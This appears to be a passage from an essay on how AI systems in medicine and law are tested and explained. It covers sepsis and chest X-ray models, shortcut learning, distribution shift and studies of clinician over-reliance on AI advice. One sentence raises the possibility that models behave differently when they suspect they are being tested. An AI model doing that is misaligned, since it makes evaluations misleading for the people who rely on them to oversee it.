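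Courts have the least use for these explanations when they decide whether to admit evidence. A heat map of one face match doesn't show how often the program is wrong, which is what a judge most needs to know if nobody can explain the program in full. But if the map suggested that the program had matched two photographs by their backgrounds, a defence lawyer could ask for another run with the backgrounds removed.

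## Whether testing can find the failures that matter

To measure how often a face recognition program is wrong, testers have to run it on photographs of known people and count the mistakes. Hospitals and banks use the same kind of count, which is good evidence about common mistakes in familiar cases. But the most harmful failures are often rare or affect only a small group of people, and some don't show up as mistakes in the test data.

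### What a clean result proves

Suppose a program makes no mistakes on n test cases. If p is its true failure rate and the cases are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A tester who wants 95% confidence works out which failure rate would make that chance just 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

If a system has no failures in n test cases, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This limit is about 1% after 300 cases and 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure during the test raises it to about 4.7/n.

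Showing that a disastrous failure is rare takes a very large number of tests. If a hospital wants to show that a program recommends a fatal dose less than once in a million prescriptions, it has to check three million prescriptions and find no fatal doses.

The cases also have to be independent. A sepsis model that scores patients every hour will produce almost 3,000 scores for 30 patients in four days, but if it misjudges one patient, it will probably do so dozens of times in a row. Under the rule, the hospital has tested the model on closer to 30 cases than 3,000.

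A tester counts a failure only when the output disagrees with the recorded answer, so no number of extra records from the same hospitals would have exposed the pneumonia model's misleading rule about asthma.

### Groups hidden in an average

High overall accuracy can hide a program's poor performance for one group of people. Suppose a program is right for 99% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and for 59% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. In a test on 1,000 patients, 41 of the 50 mistakes would affect the 100 patients in the smaller group.

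A hospital can discover that a system fails more often for a smaller group of patients by counting that group's errors separately, provided it knows who belongs to the group and tests enough of them. To show that the failure rate in a group is below 1%, a tester needs 300 of its members and no failures. If the group makes up 2% of patients, that means testing 15,000 people. A tester who checks dozens of groups will also find some that appear to have high failure rates by chance.

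Finding a failure that affects one group is harder if nobody has recorded who belongs to it. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, recount a well-known example, a network for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. The network's AUROC was 0.940 on images with a drain and only 0.770 on images without one. It was therefore worse at finding untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

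The overall figure mostly reflected the easy cases. Of the 2,665 test images showing a collapsed lung that Pedersen and colleagues used from the same collection, 1,692 also showed a drain. The original labels didn't mention drains, so other researchers had to mark them by hand in thousands of images. A program then labelled the images without a collapsed lung, but not very well. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images, three labelled "no drain" had one. These errors make it hard to interpret their own test of a different model, in which the gap was much smaller (0.840 with drains and 0.812 without).

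### X-ray models that learned shortcuts

A chest drain is an example of a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the data but has no bearing on the real question. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built similar networks to find out what the networks had learned.

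Like the earlier teams, they got their images of people with and without Covid-19 from different places. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore perfectly predicted the diagnosis.

The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but they lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the images all came from one region, but those networks did badly on the first collection too.

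The tests at new hospitals showed that the network had a problem but didn't identify the cause. DeGrave and colleagues then made heat maps, which often highlighted the edges of the image, added arrows, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters affected the network's output, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimate of the odds of Covid-19 shifted much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

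Testing exposed the fault and inspection suggested its cause, but the swap that confirmed the cause was another black-box test, which anyone able to run the network could have done.

DeGrave and colleagues think hospitals should not use such models until someone has inspected them in this way, because a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. Their networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as old ones. If men at both hospitals are more likely to have Covid-19, a network can get some answers right at both just by recognising men. This is a good argument for inspection, although the Covid-19 networks did so badly in Spain that a hospital would have had reason to reject them without seeing a heat map.

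Researchers have since developed more systematic ways to look for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each check a dataset for one irrelevant property. For instance, if a program can distinguish the positive images from the negative ones by sharpness alone, a network trained on those images could do the same. The programs found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Even when the programs find no differences, a dataset may still contain shortcuts based on properties that no one thought to check.

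Newer and larger models still have the problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) explains that pretraining on a huge number of images makes a network more accurate overall but doesn't stop it from using a visible feature that happens to go with the disease. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested several recent models by editing real X-rays. Their software adds signs of one disease to a healthy chest and leaves the rest of the image mostly unchanged. A model that recognises each disease by its own signs should raise its estimate for the added disease and keep its other estimates the same.

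None of the models passed. After the software added a lung mass, even Ark+, the model that relied least on shortcuts, ranked patients 20 to 58 percentile points higher for every other disease. It seems to have learned that people with one serious problem often have others, which is true of hospital patients in general but doesn't help a doctor diagnose one of them. Some of the higher rankings may have been correct, since radiologists noticed that the software often enlarged the heart as well. When Cooke and colleagues trained a model partly on edited images, it became more accurate and mostly stopped ranking patients higher for diseases that hadn't been added, but it tended to miss a disease if the patient also had another.

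Some developers still don't run such checks. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* describes a program that distinguishes Covid-19 from other viral pneumonias. Its developers tested it at one outside hospital, on a group that included only 59 patients with other viral pneumonias. They acknowledge that they never covered the markers or borders to see whether the program was using them.

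### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a medical model in wide use was in predicting sepsis. Epic Systems, whose software runs in more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals were soon using it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model identified just 183 of the patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

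The two figures differ so much mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a doctor responded to it, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis. The researchers ignored any score the model produced after a doctor had acted, because an alert is no use by then.

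Testing exposed this failure without anyone looking inside the model, but it took about three years, and hospitals were using the model throughout. Inspection might have raised concerns sooner. The model was a form of logistic regression, which a statistician could have read if Epic had published it, and one of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. A doctor who saw that would probably have suspected that the model was partly detecting other doctors' suspicions. But the formula alone couldn't have shown that the model would miss two thirds of cases, and it wouldn't have included the billing codes.

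Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so it is harder to read than the first, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The test was prospective, using the scores the model produced as patients came in. In each system they set the threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

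| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first in all four systems, where the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This is evidence against the idea that hospitals are always safer with the simpler model, but Epic also corrected some of the earlier mistakes in method, so the trees may not account for all of the improvement. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

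These results probably make the model look slightly better than it is. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had not yet had a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. A false alarm could therefore lead to the orders that make it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in the sepsis rate after the new version arrived, which suggests that this did not happen often.

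How researchers count can matter as much as how they define sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently during 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, so its scores couldn't influence doctors. They took each patient's highest score, as most studies do, and found an AUROC of 0.86. At Epic's suggested threshold, there were six false alerts for every true one.

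Tuttle and colleagues then tested whether the model could predict, at every hour of each stay, if a patient would develop sepsis in the next eight hours. This is closer to the question a doctor faces when an alert appears. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals silence repeated alerts for a few hours to spare their staff, and when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. They didn't adjust the model to their own hospitals, which would probably have helped. Wong and colleagues, who did adjust it, found a smaller drop when they counted individual scores, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over 12 hours.

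Tuttle and colleagues also found that the model performed worse among patients over 69 than its overall AUROC indicated. These patients had more than half of the sepsis cases, but the AUROC among them was only 0.75. The model raised a false alarm for almost a third of those who didn't have sepsis, compared with less than 1% for patients under 34. Part of the overall AUROC may come from giving older patients higher scores than younger ones, which doctors could do without a model.

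Neither study was designed to show whether patients are more likely to survive when doctors see the scores. A trial that randomly assigned some wards to use the model could measure this, and London would ask for one. The trial could also reveal faults that don't show up in the records, like the asthma rule, but only after some patients had died, and only if the researchers thought to look at those patients' group separately.

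### When the patients or the model change

Even a thorough test is out of date once the cases change. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built and tested on and the cases it is used on. Hatherley gives several examples. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the model receives the same facts in a different format. Richer people may move into the area, bringing different illnesses. Or a celebrity may announce that they have a rare disease, leading people who would never have seen a doctor about it to ask for a test.

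Moving a model to another hospital can have the same effect. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network caught 42% of the patients with fluid in their lungs at the original hospital, but less than 1% (one of 121) at Stanford.

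The AUROC at Stanford was still above 0.82. The network generally gave patients with fluid in their lungs higher scores than the others, but nearly all of those scores were below the threshold that had worked at the original hospital. A manager who saw only the AUROC would have thought the network was working well. Choosing a new threshold would fix this, but that requires local cases with reliable diagnoses, and someone has to notice the problem.

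Chapagai and colleagues also checked whether heat maps could warn doctors about individual mistakes at the new hospitals. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, since a focus on irrelevant areas could signal a mistake. This measure was almost no help. In Hanoi, 57% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced this to 50%, while keeping the half the network was most confident about reduced it to 42%. A radiologist might notice things in a map that this measure ignores. But heat maps seem better suited to finding a fault that affects many images, as DeGrave and colleagues used them, than to picking out the images a network has misread.

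Developers usually respond to distribution shift by retraining the model on newer data. People who use a system every day learn when to trust it, but retraining can change the behaviour they have learned to expect. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour.

An update that makes a system more accurate can still make its users' decisions worse. Suppose a program misreads 100 of every 1,000 X-rays, and all 100 are among the 200 that staff took with a portable machine. A radiologist who has noticed this rereads the portable images and corrects 80 of the mistakes, which leaves 20. After an update, the program misreads only 60 images, none of them taken with the portable machine. If the radiologist keeps rereading only the portable images, all 60 mistakes will go uncorrected. Hatherley cites research in which the accuracy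 of people working with a system fell sharply after an update and recovered as they got used to the new version. In a hospital, patients would be harmed by mistakes made during that period.

Copies of the same model can also diverge when each hospital adjusts its own. A nurse who moved from Michigan to Emory would find that a score of 30 on Epic's model, well above Michigan's threshold, was below Emory's.

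A developer can help users see what an update has changed by running the old and new versions on the same past cases and listing the kinds of patient on whom they disagree. This doesn't require anyone to understand either version, and it is more useful than explaining the new version's outputs one at a time, which doesn't tell users what has changed. Hatherley also considers favouring updates that stay right wherever the old version was right, but thinks all the available remedies have limitations.

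Regulators have not settled what developers must do after a release. Kourounis and colleagues note that European rules are still written for a "locked" model, which changes only when its maker issues a new version for review. Monitoring requirements for models that keep learning from new data remain incomplete. Monitoring is also slow when failures are rare. A hospital that sees 300 patients of a certain kind each year needs a year without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and strictly speaking it must start again after each update.

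### Models with no fixed task

The 3/n rule assumes that a tester can sample from the cases a system will be used on. For a sepsis model, those cases are the adults who come to a particular hospital. Nobody can list the cases for a large language model, since the same lawyer may use it in one day to summarise a lease, translate a witness statement and work out a filing deadline. Testing it on one of these tasks gives only weak evidence about the others.

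A model that can do hard tasks may still fail at easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote the questions in groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Among all 18 models, the gap between a model's score with several chances and its consistent score ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture.

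These figures exaggerate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The gap between single and repeated success still matters to anyone who plans to use a model without checking its work. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get 20 answers in a row right only 54% of the time. A lawyer who has it extract 20 dates from each contract should therefore expect at least one wrong date in almost half of the contracts.

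Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which would make test results a weaker guide to their behavior in ordinary use.

A company can partly avoid the problem by giving a general model a narrow job. If a bank uses a language model only to sort complaints into ten categories, it can test the model on a few thousand past complaints, much as it would test any other classifier. But that test doesn't cover anything else an employee asks the model to do.

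### Outputs that people can check one by one

People don't need to know how often a system is wrong when they can check each output. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and two days later KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody had yet understood it.

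But by then mathematicians knew it was correct. In Lean, every step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program called a kernel checks each step. The check doesn't depend on what the proof is about or who wrote it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got identical results, and that several checking programs, written independently in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

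A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a certain statement, but people still have to understand the statement well enough to make sure it really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already written and checked that statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

People can trust the proof without understanding Claude or relying on its record. If Claude had produced a thousand faulty proofs before this one, the kernel would have rejected them, and this one would be no less certain. People do have to trust the checkers, but these are far simpler than a language model, and an error would go unnoticed only if it affected all of them in the same way.

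A diagnosis rarely allows such a check. Sepsis has several competing definitions, so there is no single one that a computer could test a patient against. The facts that would settle the diagnosis may not exist yet when a doctor has to act. If the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, the drugs may have cured an infection or may never have been needed.

Professionals can check some parts of an output. A lawyer can look up every case that a language model cites and read what the court decided, but this won't reveal a case on the other side that the model left out. If a program marks a fracture on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at that spot and see whether there is one. If the program reports no fracture, the radiologist has to read the whole image to check, which is the work the program was supposed to save.

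## Whether explanations help professionals decide better

A radiologist without time to reread a whole X-ray has to decide whether to accept a program's finding of no fracture. Supporters hope explanations will help people make such decisions by showing when a program is wrong. Researchers have tested this hope on thousands of people, but they have measured different outcomes. Some measured whether people trusted the system more. Others measured how often people accepted its right answers and overrode its wrong ones, or whether the final decisions improved. Patients mostly need better decisions, which an explanation may not produce even when it raises trust.

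### Counting overrides

Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, and gets 80 right. A doctor sees each answer and can override it. With only two possible answers, overriding an error always gives the right answer, and overriding a correct answer always gives a wrong one. The number of right decisions is therefore

80 + errors overridden − correct answers overridden

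| Doctor | Errors overridden (of 20) | Correct answers overridden (of 80) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Ana | 15 | 10 | 85 |
| Ben | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| Overrides one in ten at random | 2 | 8 | 74 |
| Ana, with a persuasive explanation | 8 | 3 | 85 |

Ana does better than the program alone, while Ben would have done better by accepting all its answers. They override the same number of correct answers, so they differ only in how many of the program's errors they catch.

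The last row shows what can happen if an explanation only makes Ana more inclined to agree. She now accepts 89 answers instead of 75, and would probably say that she trusts the program more. She still makes 85 right decisions, but she accepts 12 wrong answers instead of five, so her over-reliance has more than doubled. A researcher would miss this increase by measuring only her accuracy, which hasn't changed, or only her trust, which would make the explanation look like a success.

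### Trust and whether it is deserved

Explanations make people trust a system more. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imaginary uses of clinical AI. The scenarios varied in eight ways, including the tool's stated accuracy and whether it gave explanations. Explainability had an estimated effect of 0.63 on the ratings, compared with 0.10 for stated accuracy. A familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among colleagues (0.64) also had far larger effects than stated accuracy.

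This is worrying if it means that doctors would trust an inaccurate tool that explains itself over an accurate one that doesn't. Whether it does depends on how far apart the stated accuracies were. A doctor may reasonably accept a drop from 95% to 92% and still refuse a tool that is right 60% of the time.

Professionals give a different ranking when researchers ask them directly. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 professionals for *Towards HCXAI*, and clinical validation and bias ranked above explainability as reasons to trust a tool. People may not know what influences their own trust, or they may answer a general question more carefully than they rate a scenario.

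Some studies count agreement with the system as a benefit. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made a decision, saw the program's advice and decided again. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with a SHAP chart, which shows how much each input contributed to the prediction. Accepting advice more readily improves decisions only if the advice is right. A doctor who accepted all 100 answers in the example above would score perfectly on acceptance but make 20 wrong decisions.

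The problem is clearest in a study of court rulings by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives the results on seven-point scales:

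| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

People's feeling that the court respected them accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect, but a court could explain a bad model as courteously as a good one, so feeling respected is not evidence that a ruling is correct.

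The study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because it measured reactions to an imagined ruling. Fewer appeals would be good if people were dropping hopeless cases, but bad if they were giving up on cases they should win. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK, the woman refused a phone contract, needed an explanation so that she could contest the decision, but explanations made people in the Dublin study less inclined to contest one.

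Researchers could test whether explanations help people recognise faulty rulings by putting a mistake, such as someone else's arrest, in half of the imagined rulings. A useful explanation would make people with a faulty ruling more likely to appeal and people with a sound one less likely. An explanation that reduced appeals equally in both groups would only be calming people.

People's preferences for certain explanations also don't show that those explanations improve decisions. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and patient proxies, people who stand in for patients, both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The proxies were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. This finding is useful to anyone writing explanations for patients, who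 may want to know what they can do differently, but it doesn't show that either group would notice a wrong diagnosis.

### Biased advice with a heat map attached

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed AI mistakes to 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to test whether explanations helped them catch the mistakes. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the failure.

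The clinicians diagnosed two patients alone and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six more patients along with a model's predictions. For three of these patients the predictions came from an ordinary model, and for the other three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. Adding the reported changes to the starting figure gives these accuracies:

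| | Ordinary model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction with heat map | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy much more than the ordinary model improved it, and the heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Even that recovery could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, though the study doesn't rule out a worthwhile effect. Clinicians who saw the biased model's heat maps were still about nine points less accurate than they had been without any AI, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

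The heat maps described in University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* did contain a warning, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. A researcher who knows about shortcuts might have realised that the model was using the bones to guess the patient's age. The map only helps a clinician notice that the highlighted area is odd. While diagnosing the patient, the clinician still has to work out why the model would use that area and decide how much to discount the prediction.

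The result is a problem for regulators who hope that explanations will protect patients from faulty models. The FDA, for example, suggests showing doctors how a program's logic applied to each patient. The result doesn't count against developers using heat maps to look for faults.

Heat maps have also added little when the AI's advice was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias.

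### Why earlier experiments looked encouraging

Before 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these experiments the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but they would have done better still by copying the AI, which was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their decisions, so an explanation could help just by being persuasive.

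Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online, some to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive and others to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone got a bonus for accuracy, and people judging reviews got an extra bonus if they were right more than 90% of the time. They couldn't earn the extra bonus by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

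People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

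Better explanations didn't solve the problem. The highlights came from LIME, which imitates a model with a simpler one and so may misrepresent it. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that one of the researchers had prepared by hand. For the logic questions, the researcher wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Because people can argue plausibly for many wrong answers, a plausible argument is weak evidence that an answer is right.

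Highlighting the evidence for the second most likely answer as well made people more willing to disagree with the AI, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Showing evidence for both answers only when the AI was unsure made people agree less with its doubtful answers, as intended, but didn't significantly improve their final decisions.

Participants thought some of the explanations helped. On the logic questions, 63% of those who got the human-written version of these changing explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. But the two groups were about equally accurate, so a company that relied on a user survey to decide whether to add the explanations would have been misled.

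*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, found similar results. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to either comparison.

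That finding is an average, so explanations could help in some experiments and do harm in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

People accept wrong answers from AI partly because checking them takes work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this work against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may as well do the task themselves or take the AI's word for it. The researchers think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one of those experiments, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as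 much effort as reading the passage.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers in easy mazes, but they reduced over-reliance in harder ones. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned them more money.

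An explanation could help a person check a program's solution to a hard maze. If the program draws its route, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful to how the program found the route, because the person doesn't need to know that to check it. The drawn route turns a hard problem into an easy check, much as a Lean proof does for mathematicians.

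Few explanations in medicine make an answer easier to check. A heat map over the lungs shows a doctor where to look, but it doesn't make it easier to decide whether the patient has pneumonia or heart failure. When a program reports a broken rib, marking the spot makes the finding much easier to check. Similarly, a program helps a lawyer much more by quoting the clause it relied on, with a page number, than by producing a fluent paragraph about why the contract is enforceable.

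Over-reliance will probably be hard to avoid as AI systems improve. Suppose a program is wrong once in every 50 answers and each answer takes three minutes to check. A nurse who checks everything spends two and a half hours for each mistake found. An explanation that cut the check to 30 seconds would reduce this to 25 minutes. But if the program improved to one mistake in every 500 answers, finding each mistake would take more than four hours, even with the quicker check. The nurse would be tempted to stop checking, and the hospital would have to decide whether the rare mistakes were serious enough to justify the time.

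Developers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues recount an experiment in which this reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. People also did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose a design by asking its staff which they preferred might therefore choose the wrong one.

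The maze studies are good evidence that over-reliance is not inevitable, but they are less useful for working out how to reduce it in a clinic. Anyone can confirm that a route leads out of a maze, whereas doctors can disagree about a diagnosis even after seeing all the evidence. Doctors also have a lot more at stake than a small bonus, and much less time.

### What the user already knows

People who are good at a task are better placed to tell when the AI is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a team that ran the same experiment with three different tasks, using an AI that was equally accurate at each. Two of the tasks gave these results:

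| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for overriding the AI and would have done better to accept its answers. They knew enough about birds to reject many of the AI's mistakes. The same pattern held across the meta-analysis, where the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

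This may also explain an exception in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. On book reviews, explaining the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and the researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few obvious blunders.

The best recent evidence on how expertise changes the effect of explanations comes from dermatology. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors got help from an AI with different kinds of explanation. Explanations from a language model easily swayed the lay people. According to OwnYourAI, a company that summarised the study, these explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than any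 other kind, and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. Wrong predictions had little effect on the doctors' final decisions.

If those figures are percentage points, lay people would still gain on average as long as the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would gain 6.5 points. So people can over-rely on AI and still make better decisions overall, and someone with no access to a doctor might sensibly accept the risk. But people who got wrong answers would be worse off, and they would have a convincing reason to believe those answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the result in the clinic, where a doctor has to find out what is wrong and also talk the patient out of the AI's diagnosis. It reports that clinical training greatly weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

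MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu, the lead author, as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". This is awkward for hospitals because the staff who most need advice are the least able to judge it. A specialist may be able to use a model's explanation to catch its mistakes, but a junior doctor on a night shift may be safer with a plain statement of how often the model is wrong about similar patients, and a colleague to call.

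The physicians in Jabbour's study were also trained, but the biased model still misled them, so medical training evidently doesn't protect people in every setting. The diagnoses were difficult, since the clinicians were right only 73% of the time alone, and a model's prediction influences people more when they are already unsure.

### Advice from language models

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary prose, which doctors find easier to read than a heat map or a chart of inputs. The most encouraging result so far comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description of the patient. The radiologists worked alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, whose mistakes the researchers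 did not correct.

| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points |
| A diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who read the step-by-step explanation scored 7.2 points higher than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct GPT-4's errors.

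The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the groups got different answers as well as different explanations. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it explained itself step by step, and about 15 when it didn't. If every radiologist got that one extra case right because of the advice, it would account for 5 of the 7.2 points. The rest could easily be chance in a study of this size. Adjusting for how long radiologists took and how much text they read and wrote reduced the advantage to about 2.5 points.

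The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though doctors are used to working through a list of possibilities. But this result has the same problem, because the list's first suggestion was also wrong most often.

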